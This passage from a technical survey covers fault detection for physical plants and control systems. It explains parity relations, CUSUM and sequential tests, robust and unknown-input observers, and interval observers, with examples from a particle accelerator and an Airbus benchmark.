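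Li and colleagues analyse what happens when noise tilts the estimated plane away from the true one. The residual then includes some healthy behaviour, which causes false alarms, and excludes part of the effect of a fault, which causes missed detections. The tilt is small if the commands vary enough to move the data well beyond the noise in every direction that the healthy plant allows.

A fault that is present during the recording is harder to detect. *Output behavior equivalence and simultaneous subspace identification of systems and faults* (2025) notes that if a fault acts as linear feedback, the estimated model absorbs it. For example, if the box has a leak during the recording that removes an extra 0.02 of its temperature at each step, the estimated coefficient is 0.88 instead of 0.9, and the leak never appears in the residual. Relations estimated from data test whether the plant still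 behaves as it did in the recording. If a safety proof assumes a coefficient of 0.9, only a relation computed with that coefficient tests the assumption.

### A parity relation on a particle accelerator

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, accelerates electrons with about 800 superconducting cavities. Sometimes part of a cavity wall stops superconducting. This is called a quench, and operators must then switch off the power. The existing detector raised 34 quench alarms over 15 weeks in 2020, but only 18 were real. In *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method*, Eichler, Branlard and Timm (2022) built a residual from a physical model of the cavity because they had no large set of labelled faults to learn from.

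Two equations describe the electric field in a cavity. Both contain the detuning, the gap between the driving frequency and the cavity's own resonant frequency. The detuning changes as the cavity deforms, and no sensor measures it directly. Eichler and colleagues solved each equation for the detuning and subtracted one result from the other to get a residual. A third equation describes how the detuning evolves, but using it would have required differentiating the data again, which amplifies noise, and estimating more parameters. In recordings of one event, rapid detuning had caused a false alarm in the existing detector, but the new test statistic stayed below its threshold. The residual does not use a model of how the detuning evolves, so it cannot reveal an error in such a model.

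Boukela, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *A Two-Stage Machine Learning-Aided Approach for Quench Identification at the European XFEL*, later applied the residual to 671 events from 2022. The residual test flagged 354 events as cavity faults, while manual labelling found 87 quenches. Because the test could not tell quenches from other faults, the researchers added a classifier based on examples of past quenches.

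The cavity model did not match the recordings perfectly, partly because the recordings lacked the electron beam signal. Eichler and colleagues averaged the residual over many pulses and subtracted the average, which removes any mismatch that repeats from pulse to pulse. Boukela and colleagues report that a change in the beam during a recording can still, in rare cases, cause wrong results. The subtraction would also hide a constant error in the cavity model, because that error would repeat from pulse to pulse.

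## Thresholds and sequential tests

A monitor applies its alarm rule many times a second. Suppose it runs 50 independent tests a second, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. It would then run 180,000 tests an hour and raise 180 false alarms on average. To average only one false alarm in 100,000 hours, the probability per test must fall to 1 / (180,000 × 100,000), or about 5.6 in 100 billion. It is difficult to make false alarms this rare and still catch small faults.

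In the examples below, the residual is in units of the standard deviation of its healthy noise, so a fault of size 1 shifts it by one standard deviation. Unless otherwise stated, the noise is Gaussian and independent from one test to the next.

### Fixed thresholds and confirmation times

The simplest rule raises an alarm when the residual's magnitude |r| exceeds a threshold J. A threshold of 3.3 gives a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, and 6.55 gives 5.6 in 100 billion. Roughly doubling the threshold cuts false alarms about 18-million-fold, but it also delays detection. At the higher threshold, a steady fault of size 4 takes about 4 seconds to trigger an alarm, and one of size 1 takes 400 hours on average.

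The calculation also relies on the far tail of the noise distribution, which nobody can check because 100,000 hours is more than 11 years of recording. If the noise followed a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, the same threshold would give 17 false alarms an hour.

Engineers often use a lower threshold and wait for several crossings in a row. Michèle Basseville and Igor Nikiforov call this rule a run test or counter in *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of their 1993 textbook. In aviation the wait is usually called a confirmation time. If the tests are independent and each has false-alarm probability p, the probability of N false crossings in a row is p^N. With p at 0.1% and 50 readings per second, requiring three crossings gives a false alarm about every 5,600 hours. Requiring four, which takes 0.08 seconds, gives one about every 5.6 million hours.

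However, a fault of size 1 takes nearly 400 hours to produce four crossings in a row, and the count resets whenever an intermittent fault disappears. The formula p^N also fails when the residual is correlated over time. A gust that lasts a second can push 50 successive readings over the threshold, so the second, third and fourth crossings add almost no evidence of a fault.

### The chi-square test

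With several sensors, a monitor can combine the innovations of a Kalman filter into one number:

T = Σ rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here S is the covariance that the filter predicts for the innovations, and the sum runs over the last N readings. If the model is right and the innovations are Gaussian and white, T follows a chi-square distribution with N × m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of sensors. The designer looks up the threshold in a table. For a residual with two components and a single reading, Gustafsson's formula amounts to a false-alarm probability of exp(−J/2), where J is the threshold on T. J is then 13.8 for a probability of 0.1%, and 47.2 for one false alarm in 100,000 hours.

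The test needs no list of possible faults, and it responds to extra noise as well as to a shift. But squaring the residual discards its sign, which makes the test weak at detecting small, steady shifts. Over 20 readings from one sensor, a shift of 0.5 raises T by only 0.8 of its standard deviation, but raises the plain sum of the readings by 2.2 of its standard deviations.

An error in S changes the false-alarm rate. With one sensor and one reading, the chi-square test is the same as a fixed threshold on |r|. If the real standard deviation of the noise is 10% larger than the filter assumes, the time between false alarms drops from 100,000 hours to about 2,200.

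### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from the 1940s, does not fix the number of readings in advance. For each reading, the monitor computes the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is with the fault than without it. For a fault of size *m*, this is:

s = ln [p₁(r) / p₀(r)] = m (r − m/2)

The monitor adds up these values. It declares a fault when the sum reaches an upper threshold *b*, declares the plant healthy when the sum falls to a lower threshold *a*, and otherwise takes another reading. Wald derived approximate thresholds from the acceptable probabilities of a false alarm, P_F, and a missed detection, P_M:

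b = ln [(1 − P_M) / P_F],  a = ln [P_M / (1 − P_F)]

With P_F = 0.1% and P_M = 1%, the thresholds are 6.9 and −4.6. For a fault of size 1, the SPRT needs about 14 readings on average if the fault is present and 9 if it is not. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 30 for the same error rates. Willsky's AGARD lecture states that the SPRT has the shortest expected time to a decision for given error probabilities.

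This result applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses, with the fault either present from the first reading or absent throughout. In continuous monitoring, however, a fault can begin at any time. If the sum ran through an hour of healthy operation, it would drift down to about −90,000, and a fault of size 1 would need another hour to bring it back up. The SPRT works well when something else indicates the onset. With two identical sensors, for example, a disagreement between them can start an SPRT to find which one has failed. A modified SPRT did this on NASA's F-8 research aircraft.

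### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed restarting the SPRT whenever its sum falls to zero. The resulting rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Dividing through by *m* gives its usual form:

g ← max(0, g + r − k), with an alarm when g ≥ h

The constant *k* is half the size of the fault that the designer wants to detect. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and readings of 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9, 1.7, 1.2, 2.1 and 0.9, the sum stays at zero for two readings, then goes to 0.9, 1.3, 2.5, 3.2, 4.8 and 5.2. The eighth reading takes the sum above h and raises the alarm, although no single reading exceeds 2.1. The estimated start of the fault is the first reading after the sum was last zero, which here is the third. The monitor runs a second sum on −r to detect negative shifts.

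Statisticians measure a CUSUM by its average run length, the mean number of tests before an alarm. On a healthy plant this should be long, and after a fault it should be short. David Siegmund's approximation for one sum is:

ARL ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166

When Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². The next table combines the formula's values for the two sums and compares the result with run lengths published by the software company SAS. The last column gives figures for a fixed threshold of 3 from JMP, SAS's statistics program.

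| Shift | CUSUM, from the formula | CUSUM, SAS | Fixed threshold of 3, JMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 469 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 140 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The formula agrees closely with the published values. Another entry in the SAS table appears to be a misprint. For one sum with h = 6, k = 0.25 and no shift, the table gives 350.80, but the formula gives 251. The intended value was probably 250.80, which is twice the table's value of 125.40 for two sums.

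These textbook settings come from factory quality control. At 50 tests a second, 465 tests last 9 seconds. For one false alarm in 100,000 hours, *h* has to rise to about 22.4. Detecting a fault of size 1 then takes 45 tests, or 0.9 seconds, compared with 400 hours for the fixed threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No other rule can do much better, under certain conditions. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, considered all rules whose mean time between false alarms is at least γ tests. He compared their mean detection delays in the worst case, meaning the worst onset time and the worst run of readings before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

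ln γ / I

and the CUSUM achieves it. Here I is the average of *s* per reading once the fault is present, which is m²/2 for a shift of size *m*. For a fault of size 1, making false alarms ten times rarer therefore costs only about 4.6 more tests. Lorden's result holds in the limit of rare false alarms. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same criterion, without needing the limit.

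Both results assume that the readings are independent and that the designer knows the distribution of the residual before and after the change. If the designer assumes the wrong fault size, the CUSUM still works but is no longer the fastest rule. An error in the healthy distribution is more serious because it also makes the false-alarm rate wrong. Someone testing a dynamics model usually knows neither distribution. The healthy one comes from the model under test, and the other would require knowing in advance how the model is wrong.

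### The generalised likelihood ratio test

If the designer does not know the fault's size, the monitor can estimate it. Willsky and Harold Jones, of the Beard–Jones filter, published a way to do this in 1976. Their generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test starts with a Kalman filter for the healthy plant. A fault of size *m* that begins at time τ adds *m* s(j, τ) to the innovation at time *j*. The designer can compute the pattern s(j, τ) beforehand for each type of fault. With one sensor and innovation variance V, the monitor computes:

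d = Σ s r / V,  a = Σ s² / V

The sums run from τ to the present. The estimated fault size is d/a, and the evidence for the fault is ℓ = d²/a. The monitor repeats this calculation for every fault type and possible onset time τ, and raises an alarm if the largest ℓ exceeds a threshold.

In the heated box with an observer gain of 0.4, a heater fault of one unit adds 1, 1.5 and 1.75 to the first three innovations. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that V = 0.018, and the innovations are 0.25, 0.24 and 0.40. The estimated heater fault is then 0.21, with ℓ = 15.1. A sensor bias of one unit starting at the same moment would add 1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the estimated bias is 0.36, with ℓ = 11.2. The data are about seven times as probable under the heater fault as under the sensor bias, so the three readings favour the heater fault but do not rule out the sensor bias.

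More readings would distinguish a heater fault from a sensor fault. But with the box held at 10, the test would still report a coefficient of 0.92 as a heater fault of about 0.2.

The GLR test has no simple recursive form, so it takes more computation than a CUSUM, and designers usually limit the search to a sliding window of recent onset times. Searching over onset times also raises the false-alarm rate for a given threshold. For one fixed onset time, ℓ exceeds 10.8 on a healthy plant 0.1% of the time, but the largest ℓ over a window exceeds it more often. If the designer knows the smallest fault worth detecting, Basseville and Nikiforov suggest restricting the search to fault sizes above that minimum.

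### What a small constant model error does

A slightly wrong model can give the healthy residual a constant offset. With *k* = 0.5, an offset of 0.6 adds an average of 0.1 to the CUSUM at every test. The sum reaches the threshold of 22.4 in about 4 seconds, and the monitor raises an alarm on a healthy plant. If the offset is smaller than *k*, the sum still drifts down on average, but more slowly, so noise can more easily carry it over the threshold. The table shows the mean time to an alarm at 50 tests a second, with both rules set for one false alarm in 100,000 hours.

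| Constant offset | Fixed threshold of 6.55 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 22.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| 0.1 | 81,000 hours | 2,800 hours |
| 0.25 | 37,000 hours | 6 hours |
| 0.5 | 7,900 hours | 11 seconds |
| 1 | 400 hours | 0.9 seconds |

An offset of a quarter of a standard deviation would be hard to see in a plot, but it makes this CUSUM useless in service, because the property that lets the CUSUM find small faults also makes it respond to small model errors.

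Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, measured this effect in simulations. He designed a CUSUM for a healthy mean of −1 and a faulty mean of 0, with a detection delay of about 20 readings. The CUSUM averaged 118,223 readings between false alarms when the healthy mean was −1, but 21,617 when it was −0.9 and only 125 when it was −0.5. By Mei's calculation, no rule with the same delay could average more than about 233 readings at −0.5, so even the best rule would have helped little.

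### Dead zones

The usual remedy is to increase *k*, which widens the CUSUM's dead zone, the range of offsets that do not accumulate. Nyberg and Frisk subtract a drift term from |r| at each step. As a rule of thumb, they make this term about as large as the residual on a healthy plant and let it vary with the operating point.

A more formal approach is to design for the hardest case. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves that, under certain conditions, the best rule for uncertain distributions is a CUSUM built on the least favourable pair of distributions. If the healthy offset can be up to 0.25 and a fault is at least 1 in size, that pair has offsets of 0.25 and 1, and *k* is their midpoint, 0.625. To keep false alarms to one in 100,000 hours at the largest healthy offset, *h* must be about 28.6.

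The wider dead zone delays detection slightly for large faults and greatly for small ones. A fault of size 1 now takes 1.5 seconds to detect instead of 0.9, and a fault of size 0.5 takes 18 minutes instead of 11 seconds.

Mei's own rule loses less performance across a range of healthy means. With the same delay of about 20 readings, it averaged 83,619 readings between false alarms when the healthy mean was −1, 19,217 when it was −0.9 and 206 when it was −0.5. The rule gives up some performance where the model is exactly right to stay fairly close to the best possible value across the range.

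### Correcting for correlation

Suppose a simplified model gives consecutive innovations on a healthy plant a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. Sums over many readings then have three times the variance the designer expected. The CUSUM set for 100,000 hours between false alarms would raise one every few minutes.

One correction is to raise the threshold. Another is to whiten the residual by subtracting the part that the previous reading predicts, which leaves r(t) − 0.5 r(t−1). After whitening, the noise is independent again, but a steady fault of size 1 shrinks to 0.58 of the new standard deviation. By Lorden's formula, detection then takes about three times as many tests as it would with independent readings. The delay is longer because correlated readings contain less information about a constant shift, not because whitening is defective. Whitening also requires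 a good estimate of the correlation, and an estimate made in calm air may not hold in turbulence.

### Thresholds that vary with input or operating point

Constant offsets are rare because the effect of a model error usually depends on the plant's operating conditions. A fixed threshold has to allow for the worst conditions, so it is too high the rest of the time. An adaptive threshold rises and falls with the expected model error.

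Nyberg and Frisk describe a version for linear plants. Suppose the designer knows that the error in the model's response to its input is never larger than δ. If H is the filter that the residual generator applies to the measured output, the threshold is:

J(t) = δ ‖H u‖

If the bound is right, and disturbances and noise do not affect the residual, model error cannot cause a false alarm. A more practical version of the threshold filters the input to emphasise the frequencies where the model is poor, adds a constant for noise, and smooths the result. The designer has to tune it by hand.

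If the heated box's true coefficient is between 0.88 and 0.92 and its sensor is off by at most 0.1, the one-step residual of a healthy box never exceeds 0.02|y| + 0.192, where y is the sensor reading. This threshold is 0.19 at a reading of zero, 0.39 at 10 and 0.79 at 30, whereas a fixed threshold covering the same readings would have to be 0.79 throughout. Because the limits are hard, the monitor needs no probabilities. Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficient still reduces sensitivity. At a reading of 10, the monitor is certain to detect only heater faults larger than about 0.78, compared with 0.38 if the coefficient is known exactly.

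A threshold on an estimated parameter, unlike one on a residual, has to shrink as the input grows. In Nyberg and Frisk's example, the monitor estimates *b* from a sensor reading *y = b u* + noise, where *u* is the input. The standard deviation of the estimate is inversely proportional to the size of the input, so doubling the input halves the threshold needed for a given false-alarm rate. With very little input, the threshold is so large that the test can hardly reject any value of *b*. Nyberg and Frisk warn that keeping the false-alarm rate constant in this way does not guarantee good detection, and that adaptive thresholds are no substitute for a better model.

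When a controller has a safety proof, the monitor's threshold must allow the same range of dynamics that the proof covers. A box with a coefficient of 0.919 never triggers the adaptive threshold above. That is correct if the proof covers every coefficient from 0.88 to 0.92, but if the proof assumes exactly 0.9, the monitor fails to detect that the assumption is false.

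## Filters that tolerate unmodelled dynamics

An adaptive threshold leaves the residual unchanged and raises the limit where the model is likely to be wrong. A designer can instead change the residual so that expected model errors cancel out or barely affect it. Chen (1995), in *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, calls the first approach passive robustness and the second active robustness.

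### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

An unknown-input observer estimates the state correctly whatever a disturbance *d* does, as long as the designer knows the matrix E through which *d* enters. Control theorists had a design by 1975, and Watanabe and Himmelblau applied the idea to sensor faults in 1982. In discrete time, Chen's version is:

z⁺ = N z + T B u + K y

x̂ = z + M y

Here *z* is the observer's internal state. The matrix M feeds part of the latest reading straight into the estimate, which an ordinary observer does not do. Without noise or faults, the estimation error is e = x − x̂ = T x − z, where T = I − MC. Multiplying the plant equation by T gives:

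T x⁺ = T A x + T B u + T E d

If T E = 0, the disturbance drops out. Setting N = TA − K₁C and K = K₁ + NM then leaves e⁺ = N e, and the designer chooses the gain K₁ to make N stable.

The requirement T E = 0 means that MCE = E. Chen proves that some M satisfies this exactly when

rank(CE) = rank(E)

The rank of E is the number of independent disturbances, and the rank of CE is the number of independent effects they have on the sensors one step later. The two ranks therefore differ, and the test fails, if a disturbance takes two steps to reach any sensor. Chen's other condition is that any part of the error K₁ cannot influence decays on its own.

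Because CE has one row per sensor, *m* independent sensors can cancel at most *m* disturbances. A fault monitor can cancel at most *m* − 1 and still detect faults. If it cancels *m*, the estimate ends up reproducing every sensor reading, so the residual is zero even when there is a fault. The single heated box has one sensor, so a monitor that cancels one draught cannot detect any faults.

The two coupled boxes have two sensors. Suppose that draughts of unknown strength reach box 1. The observer then takes the temperature of box 1 directly from its sensor and runs a model of box 2 only:

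x̂₂⁺ = 0.5 x̂₂ + 0.3 y₂ + 0.1 y₁ + u₂

The residual is y₂ − x̂₂. Draughts in box 1 do not affect it, but an excess of 0.2 from heater 2 moves it to 0.4.

### What else cancels

An actuator or process fault adds T F f to the error equation. Heater 1 warms the same box that the draught cools, so T cancels the heater's faults too, however large they are. A fault in sensor 1 remains visible. For example, a bias of 2 moves the residual to −0.4.

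The residual also contains no coefficient from the equation for box 1. If box 1 keeps 0.82 of its heat and the model says 0.8, the error acts as an unknown input of 0.02 x₁ and cancels out of the residual, as a draught does. This is how unknown-input observers tolerate unmodelled dynamics. Chen used this method in simulation to handle the nonlinear terms of a chemical reactor, the linearisation error of a jet engine and the parameter variations of a flight control system.

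All the errors in one state equation enter by the same route, so each uncertain equation takes one of the *m* − 1 places. If every equation is uncertain, the only relations left are between sensor readings at a single instant, and these do not test the dynamics.

A plant that fails the rank condition may still have a usable residual. Suppose a third box, with no sensor, passes 0.1 of its temperature to each of the other two, and the draught reaches only the third box. Then CE = 0, and the observer cannot estimate the full state. But the difference between the first two temperatures obeys an equation in which the third cancels:

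x₁⁺ − x₂⁺ = 0.7 (x₁ − x₂) + u₁ − u₂

*Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design* (2026) generalises this step. At each node of a network, its method finds the largest part of the state that the unknown inputs cannot reach and estimates only that part.

### Estimating the route of a model error

The designer can usually write down E for a draught from the layout of the plant. If the designer knows which coefficients are uncertain, their positions in A and B give E directly. Often, though, the designer knows only that a simplified model disagrees with the plant.

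Chen estimates the disagreement from data. The designer adds a vector *d₁* to the state equation to represent all the model error, assumes it changes slowly, and treats it as extra states. An observer for this enlarged model then estimates *d₁* over time from recordings of the plant. If the estimates all point in nearly the same direction, that direction is E. Otherwise the designer puts them side by side in a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the estimates lies along them. The few strongest directions become the columns of E.

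In the two-box plant, suppose box 1 actually keeps 0.82 of its heat and passes on 0.105, while the model uses 0.8 and 0.1. The error is (0.02, 0.005) times the temperature of box 1, so it points along (4, 1). If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the one-step residuals of the two boxes, the combination ρ₁ − 4ρ₂ cancels this error at every temperature. A fault in either heater still shows up in the combined residual, so this is better than discarding the whole equation for box 1, but sensor noise in box 2 now counts four times as much.

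The method needs as many independent sensors as the model has states. Chen argues this is often acceptable for fault detection, where engineers may have many sensors and a simple model. The recording must also be free of faults, because otherwise the procedure would include a fault's direction in E and the finished filter would cancel that fault.

A plant that runs at several operating points may have a different E at each. Chen stacks these matrices together and again keeps the strongest directions. If the stack has too many independent directions to cancel, the result is only approximately robust. Chen wrote in 1995 that researchers had studied exact decoupling extensively but had not fully demonstrated its effectiveness on real problems. Most of the uncertainty in a real plant came from modelling errors, not from disturbances that entered by a known route.

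### Parity relations for a family of models

Approximate methods accept that some model error will reach the residual and try to keep its effect small. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, posed the choice of parity weights as a minimax problem. For each candidate set of weights, the designer finds the parameter values that make the fault-free residual largest on average, then picks the weights with the smallest worst case. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, list the drawbacks: the optimisation is nonlinear and difficult, it yields a single relation rather than a ranked list, and the answer depends on the operating point.

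The dependence on the operating point can make the residual poor at detecting faults and wrong models. Suppose the heated box has settled at a constant temperature under a constant input, its coefficient is uncertain, and the only noise is in the sensor. The minimax residual is then proportional to y(k) − y(k−1), because the settled temperature is constant whatever the coefficient. This residual is perfectly robust, but it does not test the coefficient, and a constant heater fault disturbs it only until the box settles again.

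Lou and colleagues replace the worst case with an average over a finite list of models. For each model, they form the matrix of sensor histories that the healthy plant can produce, with the states scaled to their typical sizes. They place these matrices side by side and compute one singular value decomposition of the result. The directions, in order of increasing singular value, give the parity relations from most to least robust. A relation with a singular value of zero holds for every model on the list.

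For the two boxes, suppose the list contains one model in which box 1 keeps 0.78 of its heat and another in which it keeps 0.82. With two readings from each sensor and unit scaling, the best relation is the equation for box 2, with a singular value of zero. The second best has a singular value of about 0.02 and is close to the equation for box 1 with the coefficient at the midpoint, 0.8. The method produces the unknown-input observer's result by itself, and it also keeps a slightly less robust relation that still responds to heater 1.

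A relation can be robust because it responds to very little, including faults. Lou and colleagues therefore give another version of the criterion for detecting a particular fault, which subtracts the residual's squared size under the fault from its squared size on the healthy plant. The designer keeps only the relations for which this difference is negative, meaning that the residual is larger under the fault. A weakness of averaging is that a model with a low weight contributes little to the total even if it fits badly, so the residual could be large if the real plant is one the designer thought improbable.

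### The H-minus/H-infinity problem

Designers can also state the compromise in terms of gains. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the filter can amplify a disturbance, over all frequencies and directions. The H-minus index is the smallest factor by which it passes on a fault. *A Novel Observer-Centric Approach for Detecting Faults in Islanded AC Microgrids* (2022) writes the two requirements as:

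‖r_w‖ ≤ α ‖w‖,  ‖r_f‖ ≥ β ‖f‖

Here r_w is the part of the residual due to disturbances *w*, r_f is the part due to faults, and the double bars denote the size of a signal over time. The designer wants α small and β large. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls the ratio β/α the fault-to-noise gap, which is infinite when the filter cancels the disturbance exactly.

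The next table gives this ratio for a heater fault in the single box, with sensor noise of any frequency as the disturbance.

| Observer gain | Ratio for constant faults | Ratio for faults of any frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If the fault may vary at any frequency, the worst case is a heater error that changes sign at every step, and no choice of filter gain improves the ratio. In continuous time, the smallest gain from an actuator fault to the residual is usually zero, because the plant hardly responds to very fast changes. Designers therefore often limit the index to a chosen frequency range, which the FDITOOLS software supports. For constant faults, the best filter gain in the table is zero, because the ratio does not reflect how slowly the residual then responds.

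A draught in the box has the same gain as a heater fault, so the ratio can never exceed 1 if draughts count as disturbances. Exact cancellation would hide every heater fault, but this filter still lets some show in the residual. Ignoring noise, if model error and draughts together add at most 0.2 per step, a constant heater fault above 0.4 is certain to push the settled residual outside its healthy range.

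*Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026), which compares observer designs on a wind-farm benchmark, reports that for a linear plant with a known model, one formula exactly solves both the H-minus/H-infinity problem and a variant that uses the largest fault gain. The resulting filter takes its gain from the same Riccati equation as a steady-state Kalman filter and then whitens the innovation, so in this case worst-case design produces a filter that engineers already had. The calculation depends on how disturbances enter the plant, but not on how faults do.

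The formula does not cover a plant whose matrices are themselves uncertain, because the model error then depends on the state and the command. For harder problems, designers often settle for conditions that are sufficient but not necessary. The microgrid design, for example, turns the two inequalities into linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can solve. Any solution gives a valid filter, though not necessarily the best one, and a suitable filter may exist even if the software finds no solution.

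### ADDSAFE filters on the Airbus benchmark

ADDSAFE was a three-year European project, begun in 2009, to bring model-based fault detection closer to use on airliners. Airbus supplied a detailed simulation of a generic airliner with realistic faults. *Model-Based FDIR*, by Marcos, Peñín and Caramagno, reports that Airbus chose five of the 13 resulting designs to validate on its own test facilities.

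*Bridging the gap between theory and practice in LPV fault detection* (Vanek, Edelmayer and colleagues, 2014) describes two filters. The first detects faults in the left inboard aileron, a control surface on the wing. Only one sensor measures this surface, so the filter uses a model of the whole aircraft whose coefficients vary with airspeed and altitude. One stage cancels elevator and rudder faults exactly, treating them as unknown inputs. An H-infinity stage then turns what remains into an estimate of the aileron fault. Vanek and colleagues chose the design weights for this stage to allow for an error of about 4% in the ailerons' effect for slow movements, rising to 150% for fast ones.

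The left and right ailerons have the same effect on the aircraft but with opposite signs, so the model could not separate their faults. Noise and model error also made faults in the outer ailerons practically indistinguishable from faults in the inner ones.

The second filter is designed to detect a jammed elevator. Because three sensors measure the elevator's actuator and surface, the filter needs a model of only the actuator. Deimos Space, which led the project, tested both filters in simulation. The table gives detection times as a share of Airbus's time limit, which differed between the faults.

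| | Aileron filter | Elevator filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 1,200 fault-free runs | 0 | 0 |
| Missed faults in 1,000 faulty runs | 0 | 0 |
| Longest detection time, share of limit | 13.9% | 4.6% |
| Elementary software blocks | 2,159 | 75 |
| Computing time, share of allowance | 459% | 21% |

The results are good, but the aileron filter needed more than four times the available computing time. The test also used a corrected version of the aileron code, because the first version contained a bug.

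Neither filter was robust enough to work with a fixed threshold. For the aileron filter, Vanek and colleagues first recorded the largest residual during an elevator fault, 0.105, and set the threshold 50% higher. They then ran a wider set of simulations, varying speed, mass, altitude and centre of gravity by up to 10% and the aerodynamic coefficients by up to 5%, and had to make the threshold rise with the roll rate. The elevator filter's threshold had to rise with the commanded deflection, because the actuator model was less accurate at large angles. They write that when theory is applied to a complex nonlinear system, "the original design assumptions often fail".

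### Errors outside the assumed set

Each of these designs starts from a description of the possible modelling errors, given as a matrix E, a family of models or a bound on a gain. Its guarantee covers only errors that fit that description. The ADDSAFE tests only partly address this limitation. The simulation was more detailed than the design models, so the tests included errors that the filters' equations left out, and the engineers had to change the thresholds as a result. But they made those changes using simulations of the same aircraft, and a real aircraft could differ from the simulation in ways that none of those runs covered.

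The 1,200 independent fault-free runs produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.25% per run, at 95% confidence. Even if each run lasted two minutes, the runs would add up to only 40 hours of flight.

The objection applies equally to an ordinary observer, whose list contains only the error-free model. Robust design adds to the list. An error not on the list may well cause an alarm, as a wrong coefficient in box 2 would in the two-box example. An operator looking for broken heaters would count that alarm as false, but it is the correct result for someone checking the dynamics.

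For checking dynamics, errors on the list are the more serious problem, because a filter that cancels them exactly does so however large they are. Suppose a safety proof allows box 1 to keep between 0.78 and 0.82 of its heat. If box 1 actually keeps 0.96, the two-box plant is unstable and its temperatures grow without limit, but the residual designed to cancel errors in box 1 stays at zero. A filter that only reduced the effect of such errors would respond once they became large enough. As with an adaptive threshold, the filter should tolerate the same errors that the proof covers. A matrix E estimated from recordings describes how the model is usually wrong, and those errors may exceed what the proof allows.

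## Interval and zonotopic observers

A safety proof usually states its tolerances as limits, such as a coefficient between 0.78 and 0.82 or a draught of at most 0.1. Set-based monitors use such limits directly. The designer assumes hard bounds on the disturbance, the noise, the uncertain coefficients and the starting state, but no probabilities. The monitor tracks every state the plant could be in and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside the set the model allows. In 1968, Fred Schweppe proposed using ellipsoids to estimate states from such bounds.

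### Detection with sets

Suppose the monitor has narrowed the temperature of the heated box to between 9.9 and 10.2, and the sensor is off by at most 0.05. The next reading must then lie between 9.85 and 10.25, so a reading of 10.3 raises an alarm. A reading of 10.2 is acceptable and puts the temperature between 10.15 and 10.25. Combining this with the earlier range leaves 10.15 to 10.2. If the input is 1 and the disturbance is at most 0.05, the next temperature lies between 10.085 and 10.23, and the monitor repeats the check from this new range.

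A healthy plant cannot cause an alarm while the bounds hold. The true state starts inside the set, and each step keeps it there because the true disturbance is one of those the monitor allows for. Mu, Yang and Scott (2022), in *Comparison of Advanced Set-Based Fault Detection Methods*, point out that this guarantee rules out false alarms but not missed faults. Puig writes in *Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Using Set-Based Methods* that if the monitor finds no inconsistency, "nothing can be stated". The exact set is usually too complicated to store, so the computer stores a simpler shape that encloses it. The extra space never causes a false alarm, but a faulty reading can fall there unnoticed.

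### Interval observers

The simplest enclosure is an upper and a lower limit for each state. An interval observer computes them with two copies of an ordinary observer:

x_hi⁺ = (A − LC) x_hi + B u + L y + d_max + |L| v_max

x_lo⁺ = (A − LC) x_lo + B u + L y − d_max − |L| v_max

Here d_max and v_max are the largest disturbance and noise. The true state stays between the two estimates if no entry of A − LC is negative, because a higher state then never leads to a lower next state. In continuous time, only the off-diagonal entries must be non-negative (a Metzler matrix). *Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (2026) lets a car locate the one ahead by taking the midpoint of two such bounds.

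Heat flow tends to satisfy the condition, since a warmer box does not cool its neighbour, but oscillating plants often violate it. Suppose A − LC has rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). This matrix rotates the error by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15% at each step, so the observer is stable. To keep the limits valid, the designer has to swap the upper and lower estimates wherever an entry is negative, and the widths then grow as if every entry were positive. In one step, a square of possible errors becomes a smaller, tilted square, but the upright box around it is 20% wider than the original. After ten steps with no disturbance or noise, the box is 6.2 times its original width, while the true set has shrunk to 0.19 times that width.

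This growth is called the wrapping effect. Puig lists a related problem, in which a step-by-step calculation lets an unknown but constant coefficient take a new value at every step and so allows behaviour that no constant value could produce.

A designer can sometimes avoid wrapping by choosing a gain that satisfies the positivity condition, or by changing coordinates. *Time-Invariant Polytopic and Interval Observers for Uncertain Linear Systems via Non-Square Transformation* (2025) uses more coordinates than the plant has states, and gives stable bounds in an example where earlier designs with fixed coordinates could not.

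### The gap between no false alarms and certain detection

Suppose the disturbance and the noise in the heated box are each at most 0.05, and the observer gain is 0.4. Each step halves the error, and the disturbance and noise then add at most 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.07. The error therefore settles within 0.07 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.14. The noise in the current reading adds up to another 0.05, so the healthy residual stays within 0.19.

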